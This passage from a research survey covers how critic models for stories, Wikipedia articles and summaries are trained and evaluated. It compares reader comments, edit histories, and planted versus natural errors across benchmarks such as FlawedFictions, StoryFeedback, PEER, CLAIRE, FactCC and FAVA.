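CARP calculates how similar a critique is to a story. It can't write the critique itself because its encoders output only vectors, so someone has to supply possible critiques. The main test used nine fixed reviews, including "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery." Two hundred people read three stories each and chose the reviews that applied. CARP's scores matched their choices better than GPT-J's did, although GPT-J, a general-purpose language model, is more than eight times as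 large as the biggest version of CARP. However, the test used only seven stories, and none of the nine reviews described a specific mistake in any of them.

### Learning to write the comments

As a baseline, Matiana and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J on the same pairs to write critiques. The fine-tuned model predicted people's choices among the nine reviews worse than GPT-J did with only a prompt. That result is weak evidence of the quality of the critiques it writes, but the seven printed in the paper are poor.

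Four of the seven passages contain an obvious contradiction. In one, a woman drives to the beach in a sports car, then climbs off her motorcycle when she arrives. The model's critique doesn't mention the change of vehicle and instead suggests cutting something because it slows the pace. In another, a hike begins in light snow and continues in sweltering summer heat, and the critique is "I think you can cut this." The most useful of the seven critiques is a punctuation fix, changing "summers day" to "summer's day".

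A model trained to imitate commenters can easily learn to write generic critiques. Commenters might object to almost anything in a passage, so a remark that would suit any passage is a safe prediction. Replacing quotations in the training data with a placeholder helped CARP learn to match critiques with passages, but it made the generated critiques even less specific. Most of them begin with the placeholder, so the writer can't tell which sentence to cut.

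*StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) gave its critic more guidance by naming the aspect of the story to comment on, such as the ending or characters. Paid crowdworkers chose three to five aspects of a story, rated each one and explained the rating, which produced 28,099 comments. The model received the story and the name of an aspect and learned to reproduce the comment, with the same kind of loss as OpenAI's summary critic.

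The researchers hired crowdworkers partly because few readers comment on stories they dislike. Adding 17,849 filtered Reddit comments to the training data raised the average rating across the ten aspects from 2.56 to 3.26 out of 5. A critic trained to imitate such comments will learn to praise stories more often than they deserve.

Yang and Jin tried to correct for this bias in NovelCritique, a small Llama model that they fine-tuned on 176,000 reader reviews of 450 novels. Readers with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews, so the researchers removed reviews until the remaining ones matched each book's overall distribution of ratings. They also adjusted for strict and lenient readers. If a reader's ratings have mean μᵤ and standard deviation σᵤ, and those of the whole website have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a rating S becomes:

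S′ = σ (S − μᵤ) / σᵤ + μ

For example, suppose a strict reader gives 2.5 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the website's average is 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A three-star rating from this reader becomes 4.8 stars.

NovelCritique writes a critique of each aspect, then an overall assessment and a score. On 150 other novels, its scores agreed with readers' average ratings better than GPT-4o's did. This doesn't show that the critiques are accurate, since a model can predict a book's rating without identifying its flaws.

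The critic also reads only a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts, rather than the whole novel, which averages 121,000 tokens. This may be enough to judge whether the plot is dull, but a summary can hide contradictions or create new ones. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon seems to chase the prince while asleep. Their best detector reported continuity errors in 31% of the original fairy tales but in at least 45% of the summaries, whichever model had written them.

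### Planting a plot hole

Readers' comments show what they object to, but not whether they missed a contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues created FlawedFictionsMaker to plant continuity errors at known locations. One of its stories is an Irish tale narrated by a traveller called Michael Hart. Some girls invite him home, feed him and go out, and he says he "did not see them again". Later, two men carry in a corpse and order him to roast it on a spit.

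The method has six steps:

1. A language model divides the story into three acts.
2. It lists facts established in the first act and rates from 1 to 4 how much each matters to the rest of the plot. Only facts rated 2 or 3 remain, because changing a trivial fact might affect nothing and changing a central one could make the story nonsensical. In the example, the fact is that the girls leave for good.
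3. A model rewrites the whole story as if the fact were false. The girls now stay near Michael when the men arrive, and later follow him outside with worried faces.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The girls therefore leave for good and are still there afterwards.
5. A model looks at the changed lines and judges five times whether they contradict the story. The story stays in the collection only if at least four of the judgements are yes. The model also explains the contradiction.
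6. At least three people check the story and the explanation, and a majority has to accept the error.

People accepted about 70% of the roughly 300 stories they checked. The final benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 207 stories with planted errors and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. The explanations from the fifth step could be used almost unchanged as training critiques, since each one states the contradiction and people have checked it. Ahuja and colleagues suggested using the method to generate training data but did not train a critic.

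In the first of two tests, models had to detect whether a story contained a continuity error, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 76%, the same as nine English students who read a sample of 50 stories. OpenAI's o1 reached at most 71%, GPT-4o reached 64%, and several open models were close to chance. The students raised fewer false alarms than Claude but missed more errors.

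The second test required models to identify the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict, which is closer to writing a critique. Claude reported an error in 83% of the flawed stories but found the right sentences in only 64%, so in nearly a fifth of them it pointed to the wrong place. On stories averaging 2,700 words, including unaltered ones, no model scored above 0.53 on this test, while always answering "no error" would score 0.51.

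Many of the false alarms came from reading the stories too literally. Models flagged characters' bluffs and magic in fairy tales as problems. In one story, a character says he won't try any suit more than once and then tries on several different suits. Claude reported this as a contradiction.

Some of the alarms on unaltered stories were justified, however. People checked 145 of these alarms and accepted 17 as correct, including 8 of Claude's 37. The researchers removed the stories with accepted alarms from the benchmark.

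Training has since raised a small Qwen model's yes-or-no accuracy on held-out stories from 57% to 89%. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 290 of the stories. Only about 62 stories were held out, but the improvement is too large to be chance.

It is less clear what the model learned. The reward depended only on the yes-or-no answer, and GPT-4-turbo had rewritten parts of every flawed story, while humans wrote all of the sound ones. A model could therefore do well by recognising GPT-4-turbo's style in an old folk tale. One variant, which could do some of its reasoning in vectors instead of words, reached 85% while generating about eight tokens on average, hardly enough to describe a contradiction. Gurung and colleagues did not test whether their models could point to the error. Rewriting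 the sound stories too, without adding a contradiction, would make style a less useful clue.

### Finding the biggest problem

Writers would want feedback on more than contradictions. *Help Me Write a Story*, by Rashkin, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), tested more general feedback with a dataset called StoryFeedback. The researchers started with 326 very short stories and made three damaged versions of each. One of the originals, about a family that wants a group photograph on holiday in Italy, includes the lines "We asked a stranger to take it for us. They obliged."

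A program made the first version by translating the story into German and back ten times, which turned "They obliged" into "You hesitated". It made the second by swapping two neighbouring sentences, so that the family calls the picture its favourite before the stranger agrees to take it. It made the third by deleting the sentence with the request to the stranger, so the reader can't tell who obliged.

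Eight models gave feedback on all 1,304 stories, and every prompt included an instruction to say so if the story was already perfect. A quarter of the stories were originals, so if a model called stories perfect at random, about 25% of those stories would be originals. The share was highest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 52%. It was 40% for GPT-4, and the older Bloomz models did no better than chance.

This measure is a little harsh, because swapping or deleting a sentence doesn't always noticeably harm the story. Annotators who checked a sample of the feedback sometimes agreed that a damaged story was perfect. But they also often disagreed when a model called an original story perfect, so unnoticeable damage explains only some of the models' poor judgement.

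Three people evaluated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback, and their answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.94 for being specific to the story and 0.83 for suggestions that would improve it. It scored lower on whether following its feedback would fix the biggest problem (0.76) or repair the damage (0.59). The other models also did better on improving the story than on fixing its biggest problem. Averaged over all eight models, feedback was much more likely to address the damage from translation (0.58) than a swapped (0.38) or missing (0.37) sentence. A model can detect clumsy wording from a single sentence, but it has to follow what happens in the story to detect a swapped or missing one.

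Annotators also wrote their own feedback before seeing the models'. They commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence, and more often found nothing wrong, whereas the models commented more on style and on what to add or remove. A correct suggestion can still distract the writer from what most needs fixing, as nitpicks about summaries can.

### Where long stories contradict themselves

Researchers choose where to plant an error, so it helps to know where models make such errors on their own. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had various models and writing systems write stories for 2,000 prompts, most of which asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, divides contradictions into five categories and 19 subtypes. An automated checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of each contradiction.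 In one story, a box of books is labeled as a grandmother's donation from 1983, but her granddaughter remembers the donation from her middle school years in the late 1970s.

GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, with 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.52. The worst systems had rates above three. Errors in factual details and in the timeline were the most common. Longer stories contained more errors.

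Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, though their averages for individual subtypes are mostly somewhat earlier, between 34% and 49%. The contradicted facts appear on average 20% to 24% of the way through. The gap between a fact and its contradiction averages 31% of the story's length for errors about geography, but under 5% for confused narration, such as a switch from "I" to "he". A critic that reads a story in short pieces could therefore find most of the narration errors but would miss many of the geographical ones. FlawedFictionsMaker takes a fact from the first act and contradicts it later, so its errors resemble the long-range kind.

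The true error rates are probably higher than the reported ones. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55%, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it does equally well on natural errors, the real number is about 1.6 times the number it reports. Two professional web novelists found fewer than a fifth of the planted errors, but the comparison is weak because they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 stories in two days. The checker also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending.

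### The objection that taste has no ground truth

If readers disagree about what is wrong with a story, it is unclear what a critic should learn. Saunders and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, and the StoryFeedback annotations make it possible to measure the disagreement. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict.

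| Question about the feedback | α |
|---|---|
| Does it praise the story, suggest changes or both? | 0.95 |
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Would following the suggestion improve the story? | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the story's biggest problem? | 0.33 |
| If it calls the story perfect, is that right? | 0.15 |

People agreed well about what the feedback was, less about whether it would help, and hardly at all about whether a story needed any changes. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the last row to the question being subjective, because people differ on when a text is good enough. These stories are also only a few sentences long, and longer ones would give readers more to disagree about. Experience with writing or editing doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and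 Wachsmuth, 2026), which trains models to give feedback that people rate highly, used five raters with such experience, and they reached an alpha of only 0.31.

The objection is therefore partly right. A yes-or-no label for whether a story has any flaw, which worked reasonably well for summaries, would be mostly noise if it came from a single reader. But an alpha of 0.40 is well above chance, so a model could learn something about which suggestions help, especially if researchers average several people's judgements. The judgements of large groups are easier to predict. Chen and colleagues trained a model to distinguish stories with at least 50 upvotes on Reddit from stories with none, and it chose correctly in 74% of pairs. But popularity isn't the same as quality, and a critic trained on popularity may discourage anything unusual.

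Saunders and colleagues replied that readers can pick the objections that matter to them from a critic's list. The StoryFeedback results give this some support. The average score for fixing the biggest problem was 0.54 with a prompt for a single sentence of feedback, 0.68 with a prompt for a list, and 0.72 when the prompt for a list also named the kinds of problem to look for. Asking models to find the one problem in the story gave the worst result, 0.44. A longer list helps a writer who can choose among the objections because it has more chances to include the right flaw.

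This works best for a writer who knows what the story is meant to do. A beginner may not know which of eight plausible suggestions to ignore, and following all of them could make the story worse. Deciding which critiques to reward in training also requires someone to rank them, and the reply contains no ranking.

A critic can also learn the taste of one particular reader. *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) trained a model to infer a reviewer's preferences from past reviews and apply them to a new text. The test reviewers did not appear in the training data, so the model couldn't rely on memorised preferences. This approach requires each reader to be fairly consistent, but different readers can disagree.

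## Critics for encyclopedia articles

Wikipedia stores the text of an article before and after each edit, along with an optional comment explaining the change. Editors can also tag a specific fault, for example by adding "citation needed" after a sentence. Stories rarely come with such records because writers rarely publish their drafts, so researchers training story critics have to collect readers' comments or plant flaws themselves.

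An edit that corrects an article provides much of the data needed to train a critic. The old text contains a naturally occurring flaw, the editor's comment may identify it, and the new text is a refinement. But many edits add material, change the formatting or vandalise the article, so researchers first have to find the corrections.

### From edits to labelled sentences

Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*, used simple rules to infer the purpose of an edit. They took 6.5 million edits from 100,000 articles and dropped those that other editors soon undid. If an edit matched the rule for fixing a type of flaw, they labelled the old sentence as having that flaw. In one article, an editor changed "it is believed to involve" to "Tourette's is believed to involve", so the old sentence became an example of unclear writing. Their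 examples of good sentences came from Featured Articles, which have passed Wikipedia's most demanding review.

Nine experienced editors labeled 434 edits to test the rules. At least three editors judged each edit, and a category applied if any of them chose it.

| Flaw in the old sentence | Main rule for the edit | Precision of the rule | Share of all 434 edits in the category | Agreement between editors (α) |
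|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | Adds a citation | 94% | 24% | 0.59 |
| Biased wording | Has "POV" (point of view) or "pointy" in its comment and changes only one line | 70% | 41% | 0.02 |
| Unclear wording | Adds at most ten words and deletes at most five | 73% | 75% | 0.17 |

The citation rule clearly works. The rule for unclear wording failed this test, since picking edits at random would have been right 75% of the time. The rule for bias is much better than random selection, but the editors agreed about bias hardly more than chance would predict (α = 0.02). All three rules missed at least half of the relevant edits, which did not worry Asthana and colleagues because Wikipedia has over a billion edits to draw on.

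They then compared their bias labels with those from an earlier project, in which crowdworkers had judged sentences from edits with "POV" in the comment. They trained the same kind of small neural network on each set. On test sentences labelled by the edit rules, the network trained on edits had an F1 score of 0.83, and the one trained on crowdworkers' labels had 0.72. (The paper's introduction reports a 22% gain in F1, but that number matches the gap in a different measure.) The scores were closer, at 0.82 and 0.79, when the test used biased sentences chosen by crowdworkers and unbiased sentences from Featured Articles.

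On a third test set, the network trained on edits scored lower, at 0.56 against 0.67. Crowdworkers had labelled both the biased and the neutral sentences in this set, and all of them came from edits with "POV" in the comment. The network therefore couldn't rely on recognising the polished style of Featured Articles, which may have helped it on the other two sets. Asthana and colleagues attribute the lower score to the crowdworkers' labelling. One of the researchers, who is also a Wikipedia editor, checked five of the "neutral" sentences and found problems in four. Both explanations could be true, and five sentences are too few to tell. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of label quality, because the edits supplied 57 times as many training examples.

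Even a perfect classifier of this kind would be a very limited critic. A program could turn its output into a stock sentence such as "This needs a citation", but a writer correcting bias also needs to know which words are biased and why.

### Learning from editors' comments

Marrese-Taylor, Loyola and Matsuo (2019), in *An Edit-centric Approach for Wikipedia Article Quality Assessment*, trained a network to read an edit, rate the quality of the resulting article and generate the comment the editor left with the edit. They used the histories of heavily edited articles, such as those on Barack Obama and Pink Floyd. Learning to generate comments usually improved the ratings slightly by F1, but often not by accuracy. The generated comments overlapped only modestly with the real ones, scoring between 0.20 and 0.43 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1.

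The network describes an edit that somebody has already made. It is given both versions of the text, so it can write that an editor removed an unsourced claim even if it couldn't have found that claim itself. A critic has to find the flaw from the old version alone.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, came closer to this. PEER, which stands for Plan, Edit, Explain, Repeat, is a language model from Meta that learned from about five million Wikipedia edits. Its input is the old text and up to three documents with relevant background, such as the sources the article cites. It first writes a plan, for which the editor's comment serves as the training example, and then the new text. The loss is:

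Loss = − log p(comment | old text, documents) − log p(new text | old text, documents, comment)

The first term has the same form as the loss for OpenAI's critic, with the documents as extra evidence. The second trains the model to make the revision.

Real comments are often vague or missing, so Schick and colleagues trained a second model, PEER-Explain, to write new ones. It reads both versions of the text and proposes several comments. The researchers keep the one that makes the actual edit most probable:

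Best comment = the candidate that maximises p(new text | old text, documents, candidate)

For an edit that added a reference to a draft of the researchers' own paper, the model gave the tokens in the new text an average probability of 0.16 with the comment "add citation" and 0.26 with "add reference to Napoles et al., 2017". The more specific comment is more useful, but for most of the training data the researchers excluded comments that shared words with the edit, because they would reveal the answer. That restriction would be a mistake for a critic, since a good critique often has to quote the faulty words.

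Both the comments and the documents helped PEER revise Wikipedia articles. Given the editor's comment and the documents, it reproduced the editor's new text exactly in 23.1% of cases. The figure was 18.0% for versions trained and tested without comments, 19.8% without documents, and 13.5% without either. The benefit of the documents is probably overstated, because the search query that found them included the editor's new text, which isn't available to someone who wants to know what is wrong with an article.

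PEER can also work on sites whose edit histories it has never seen. A third model, PEER-Undo, takes a finished text and writes a plausible earlier version, which gives PEER an artificial edit to learn from. Training on these edits raised the overlap between PEER's changes and the real ones from 4.4% to 8.1% on questions from a gardening forum, though PEER still missed most of what the writers had changed.

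One of the published sessions contains something close to a critique. A user told PEER to "add info on the scandal", and it made up a scandal about internet censorship, although the documents mentioned none. When the user left the next step to PEER, it wrote "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the made-up claim. This is a single, hand-picked example, and Schick and colleagues report that PEER's output often contained false or unsupported statements. They measured the quality of its edits but not whether its comments correctly identified problems.

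### Flaws that need outside evidence

You can spot a missing citation by reading the article, but you have to check the source to know whether a citation supports the text. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes how volunteers deal with this problem in articles written with AI. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources that existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but it still makes mistakes.

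Edit histories have drawbacks as training data for such a tool. Asthana and colleagues' citation rule records only that an editor added a source, not whether the source supports the sentence. PEER's data includes the text of many cited sources, but Schick and colleagues had to discard edits whose sources they could not retrieve, such as web pages that no longer existed. The remaining edits provide few training examples of claims that rest on printed books.

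Outdated facts have to be checked against evidence newer than the article. Schick and colleagues tested PEER on passages that needed updating, with other Wikipedia text as evidence. PEER's updates shared more words with the editors' versions than InstructGPT's did (33.9% against 23.4%), although InstructGPT was more than 50 times as large. A model trained specifically for this task reached 47.4%. These results provide little evidence about criticism, because every passage in the test was known to need an update, and a critic would also have to recognise when nothing has changed.

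Contradictions between articles are harder still, because the critic first has to find the other article. In preliminary studies, Semnani and colleagues found that people were generally good at judging whether two statements conflict but slow to find the relevant pages. Their system, CLAIRE, therefore does the searching and leaves the final decision to an editor. It checks one small fact at a time:

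1. A language model searches Wikipedia for passages related to the fact.
2. It reads the results and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps.
3. If two people or places might share a name, it gathers information to tell them apart. It can also request an explanation of a technical term, such as the rules for a tie-break in tennis.
4. It gives the fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and shows the editor the evidence.

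The researchers gave instructions and examples to existing models, mainly GPT-4o, rather than training one for this task. To estimate how common contradictions are, they ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, giving an estimate of 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate may be higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. Nearly half of its warnings were unconfirmed, so an editor who acted on all of them would often change something that was fine.

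Many false alarms came from missing context. CLAIRE confused people with the same name, compared figures from different years and treated harmless rounding as an error. It also flagged a Japanese album because one article called it "DoriMusu 1" and another used the English title, "Dreams 1".

Semnani and colleagues also built a benchmark, WikiCollide, from 955 facts in important Wikipedia articles. Of these facts, 331 contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. More than half of the contradictions are about numbers, and 42% of those are off by just one, often in a date. CLAIRE scored 75.1% on the test set, measured by AUROC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen contradictory fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would get 50%. A much simpler system, which searched once and then asked the model for a verdict, scored 73.0%. The test set has only 478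 facts, so that difference could be chance.

Each contradictory fact in WikiCollide comes with the conflicting passage and a written explanation, so it could serve as a training example for a critic. But there are few of them, and the researchers used them only for evaluation. In their test, eight editors each spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another without it. The editors found more contradictions with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident in identifying them. The studies of AI-assisted fact-checking suggest that such confidence is a weak sign of accuracy.

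### Checks that Wikipedia now uses

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has deployed much simpler checks than CLAIRE. These checks prompt new editors before they publish a change or when they look for something to improve.

Wikipedia's Tone Check warns newcomers about promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language in text they are adding. According to the Wikipedia page *Edit check/Tone Check*, it uses BERT, a small language model, and is the first edit check to use machine learning. It classifies the text but doesn't write a critique.

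Wikimedia began testing Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gives results from the first two weeks. The warning appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added new content, or 9%. In 57% of the edits with a warning, the user dismissed at least one. Other editors undid edits with warnings less often than comparable edits in the control group, by a relative 5% on desktop and 19% on mobile. When users revised their text, the rate of undone edits was about half that of the control group. These results are encouraging but very uncertain because there were so few edits, and people who are willing to revise their text may write better edits anyway. According to a task list on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia has since made the check a default feature on the wikis that took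 part.

Another feature, Revise Tone, points newcomers to passages in existing articles that may need a more neutral tone. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that newcomers' task completion rate was 38.7% higher than for the usual copyediting task, with no drop in the quality of their edits. This suggests that newcomers find it easier to start with a specific passage and a named problem than with a general request to improve an article, though the completion rate doesn't measure how often the passages were biased. In July 2026, Wikimedia made the feature available to everyone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias.

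The most detailed results are for Reference Check, which asks newcomers for a citation when they add content without one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[WE 1.1] Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check* covers a month on English Wikipedia in late 2025.

| Outcome | Desktop, without the check | Desktop, with it | Mobile, without the check | Mobile, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
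| Edit includes a new reference (only edits that nobody undid within 48 hours) | 30.7% | 68.2% | 2.8% | 48.9% |
| Other editors undo the edit within 48 hours | 24.5% | 22.1% | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| User finishes and publishes the edit | 94.0% | 87.6% | 74.1% | 69.4% |

The comparison covers edits where the check appeared and control-group edits where it would have appeared. Among everyone with access to the check, 68.3% of edits included a new reference, compared with 56.3% among everyone without it, so the effect on references is well supported. The fall in undone edits is less certain because, under the most cautious statistical model, it could be due to chance. Part of the fall might also come from people who gave up when they saw the warning, since other editors would have undone some of their edits.

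The experiment also didn't measure whether the new references supported the text. A newcomer could satisfy the check with an irrelevant source, like those in the beetle article. Reference Check was running on every Wikipedia by February 2026, according to Wikipedia's Tech News page (2026).

### What edits and tags leave out

Text that editors haven't flagged may still contain flaws. Asthana and colleagues report that only 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles rank as high quality, and that editors rarely tag individual sentences. If researchers treated every untagged sentence as sound, they would teach a critic to ignore flaws that nobody had marked. Semnani and colleagues' annotators read 21 passages on average before they called a fact consistent, and even that couldn't prove that no contradiction existed.

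Editors correct the flaws they notice, so a critic trained on their corrections will have many examples of puffed-up adjectives and few of dates that are wrong by a year. This is a problem if the critic is meant to find what people overlook.

Tags can also be out of date. An earlier dataset of Wikipedia contradictions relied on editors' tags, and Semnani and colleagues found that many of the tagged contradictions had since been resolved. A critic trained on the current text with the old tags would learn to object to contradictions that are no longer there.

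Most edit comments explain too little to serve as critiques. When Asthana and colleagues' expert reviewed a sentence about lands "questionably granted" to a family, he objected that "questionably" needed a citation and wasn't neutral, and suggested naming who had questioned the grant. An ordinary edit comment might have been just "POV". A language model can expand such a comment by comparing the two versions, as PEER-Explain does, but it has to guess the editor's reasons. The editor may also be biased. If someone changes "annexation" to "liberation" and calls it a correction for neutrality, an editor on the other side of the conflict would call the original sentence neutral and the new one biased.

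The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reviews a study that gave general-purpose models such as ChatGPT the neutrality policy without the edit history. The models detected violations "better than random individuals...but worse than expert editors", and when asked to fix biased text, they sometimes changed more than necessary. The study first appeared in 2024, so current models may do better. But its results fit with the editors' low agreement in Asthana and colleagues' test, because much of the policy's meaning depends on how people apply it, which a model can learn from edits but not from the written rules alone.

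A planning note on Wikimedia Phabricator argues that Wikimedia has to evaluate the tone model separately for each language's Wikipedia, because each has its own rules about what counts as biased language. Wikimedia lets each project set how confident the model must be before a warning appears, according to *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org*, also on Phabricator. A higher threshold will reduce false alarms, but it can't correct a model that has learned another community's idea of neutrality.

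## From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors are useful for training only if a model that learns from them also finds natural ones. Most of the evidence comes from models that give a verdict on a text or mark its faulty words, rather than write a critique. The results still matter for critique models, because a model has to find a flaw before it can describe it.

### Rule-based errors in news summaries

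*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes FactCC, an early summary checker trained entirely on examples generated by a program. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues had noticed that summarizers mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, so their program took sentences from news articles and swapped one of these, or added or removed a "not". For examples without errors, the program left sentences unchanged or paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. Half of the roughly one million examples contained an error.

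One planted error turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the article. Natural errors can be subtler. One article reported that police had arrested the mother of a quadriplegic man, and a summarizer gave her name and age to the son.

FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from ten real summarizers. The same kind of model scored only about 52% when trained on existing datasets for the related tasks of logical inference and fact-checking. Training on planted errors of roughly the right kind therefore worked better than training on good examples of a different task. Crowdworkers also checked summaries 21% faster, and agreed with one another more often, when a version of FactCC highlighted the relevant words. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but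 which are hard to produce with a rule.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested such training data more thoroughly. They used news summaries from CNN/DailyMail, which run to several sentences and stay close to the article's wording, and from XSum, which condense a BBC article into one sentence. Besides using FactCC's rules, they tried to produce more realistic errors by having a model paraphrase a summary and keeping its tenth-best attempt. The table gives balanced accuracy on real summarizers' output, with ranges covering different types of checker. Guessing would score 50%.

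| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 55.9% at best | 65.6–78.7% |

The CNN/DailyMail checkers scored over 90% on planted errors held out from training. They lost much of that accuracy on real errors, and the XSum checkers lost nearly all of theirs. Making the planted errors more realistic did not help on CNN/DailyMail and made little difference on XSum.

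Summarizers make different mistakes on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors in the XSum summaries they examined added information that the article didn't contain. FactCC's rules create errors by swapping in names and numbers from the same article, so a checker trained on them learns little about invented information. On CNN/DailyMail, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences. For example, one summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

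The examples treated as correct may also have been part of the problem. The method assumes the reference summaries are accurate, but Goyal and Durrett cite earlier research that found errors or unsupported statements in about 75% of XSum's. A checker trained on them may learn to accept the kind of invention it should catch.

The last row of the table shows that natural errors can also be the wrong training data. The XSum checkers trained on human labels did worse on CNN/DailyMail than the checkers trained on planted errors designed for CNN/DailyMail. It seems to matter whether the training errors resemble those in the text being checked, and natural errors from a different source may not.

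Goyal and Durrett also found that accuracy on real errors fluctuated widely during training while accuracy on planted ones stayed constant. Researchers therefore need some real errors to decide which version of a model to keep, even if they train only on planted ones.

Researchers in machine translation have raised similar objections. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from the worst natural ones, in which a translation repeats itself or loses its connection to the source.

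In 2025 and 2026, researchers had many alternatives to rule-based training. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) survey detectors of unsupported statements. Some prompt a general-purpose model to judge the text, and others split it into claims and check each against retrieved evidence. Researchers also train models to mark errors in ordinary model output and train classifiers to read a model's activations. Such detectors can work on text from models whose output they weren't trained on. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on mathematical data generated by GPT-4o-mini also worked well on the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Qwen model.

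### Errors written by a language model

Researchers continued to plant errors, but they used language models instead of rules for much of the work. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, used this approach to train FAVA, which marks faulty words, names the type of error and suggests a correction. FAVA's output is closer to a critique than FactCC's verdict, although it doesn't explain what is wrong.

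The researchers took about 35,000 Wikipedia passages and had ChatGPT rewrite them in various styles, such as a blog post or a text message. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors of six types. The researchers trained FAVA, a small Llama 2 model, to restore the correct version of each passage, using the original Wikipedia passage and four other Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence.

| Type of error | Example about the footballer Lionel Messi | Share of planted errors | Share of errors by the largest Llama 2 model |
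|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, date or other detail | He was born on 12 June (it was 24 June) | 21.2% | 55.7% |
| Wrong relation | He acquired the club PSG | 19.9% | 2.8% |
| Sentence that is false as a whole | He was never Argentina's captain | 15.3% | 19.9% |
| Invented thing | He has a famous "airplane kick" | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| Opinion stated as fact | He is the world's best player | 14.1% | 5.8% |
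| Claim that nobody can verify | He enjoys singing to his family | 14.9% | 6.3% |

The models inserted one type of error at a time, because ChatGPT confused the types when it had to insert several at once. People rated 50 passages from 0 to 2 for how realistic and varied the errors were. Passages with errors inserted one type at a time scored 1.36, compared with 0.9 for those with errors inserted all at once. Mishra and colleagues did not report whether the more realistic errors also produced a better detector.

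FAVA's developers tested it on ordinary responses by ChatGPT and Llama 2, in which students had marked the errors. Its F1 score for finding the right types of error was 48.1% on ChatGPT's responses and 47.2% on those of the largest Llama 2 model. GPT-4 scored 34.2% and 42.5%, but without the retrieved documents that FAVA could use. ChatGPT, which did have those documents, scored 24.4% and 27.8%. At judging only whether a sentence contained any error, FAVA scored about 80% on both sets of responses.

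FAVA clearly learned something about natural errors from the planted ones, since it was a small model and beat much larger ones of its time. But people who checked its output on 50 responses judged only 55.7% of its error reports to be correct. The researchers attribute its trouble with invented and unverifiable claims to a lack of evidence, because FAVA reads only five documents and checking such claims may require a much longer search. They did not train a second version of FAVA on natural errors, so we can't tell from the study how much accuracy it lost by training on planted ones.

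### One critic, two training sets

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, with a critic that checks whether an answer uses a table correctly. In one example, a model asked which country won the most silver medals named the Soviet Union, because it mistook that country's seven golds for silvers. Sweden had the most silvers, with four.

The main version, Critic-4B, learned from natural errors. The researchers collected a Qwen model's answers to one set of table questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled each part of an answer as containing an error or not. The other version, Critic-4B-Synthetic, learned from errors created by rules that swapped a value the answer used with one from another row or column, removed from the table a row the answer used, or dropped an item from a list in the answer.

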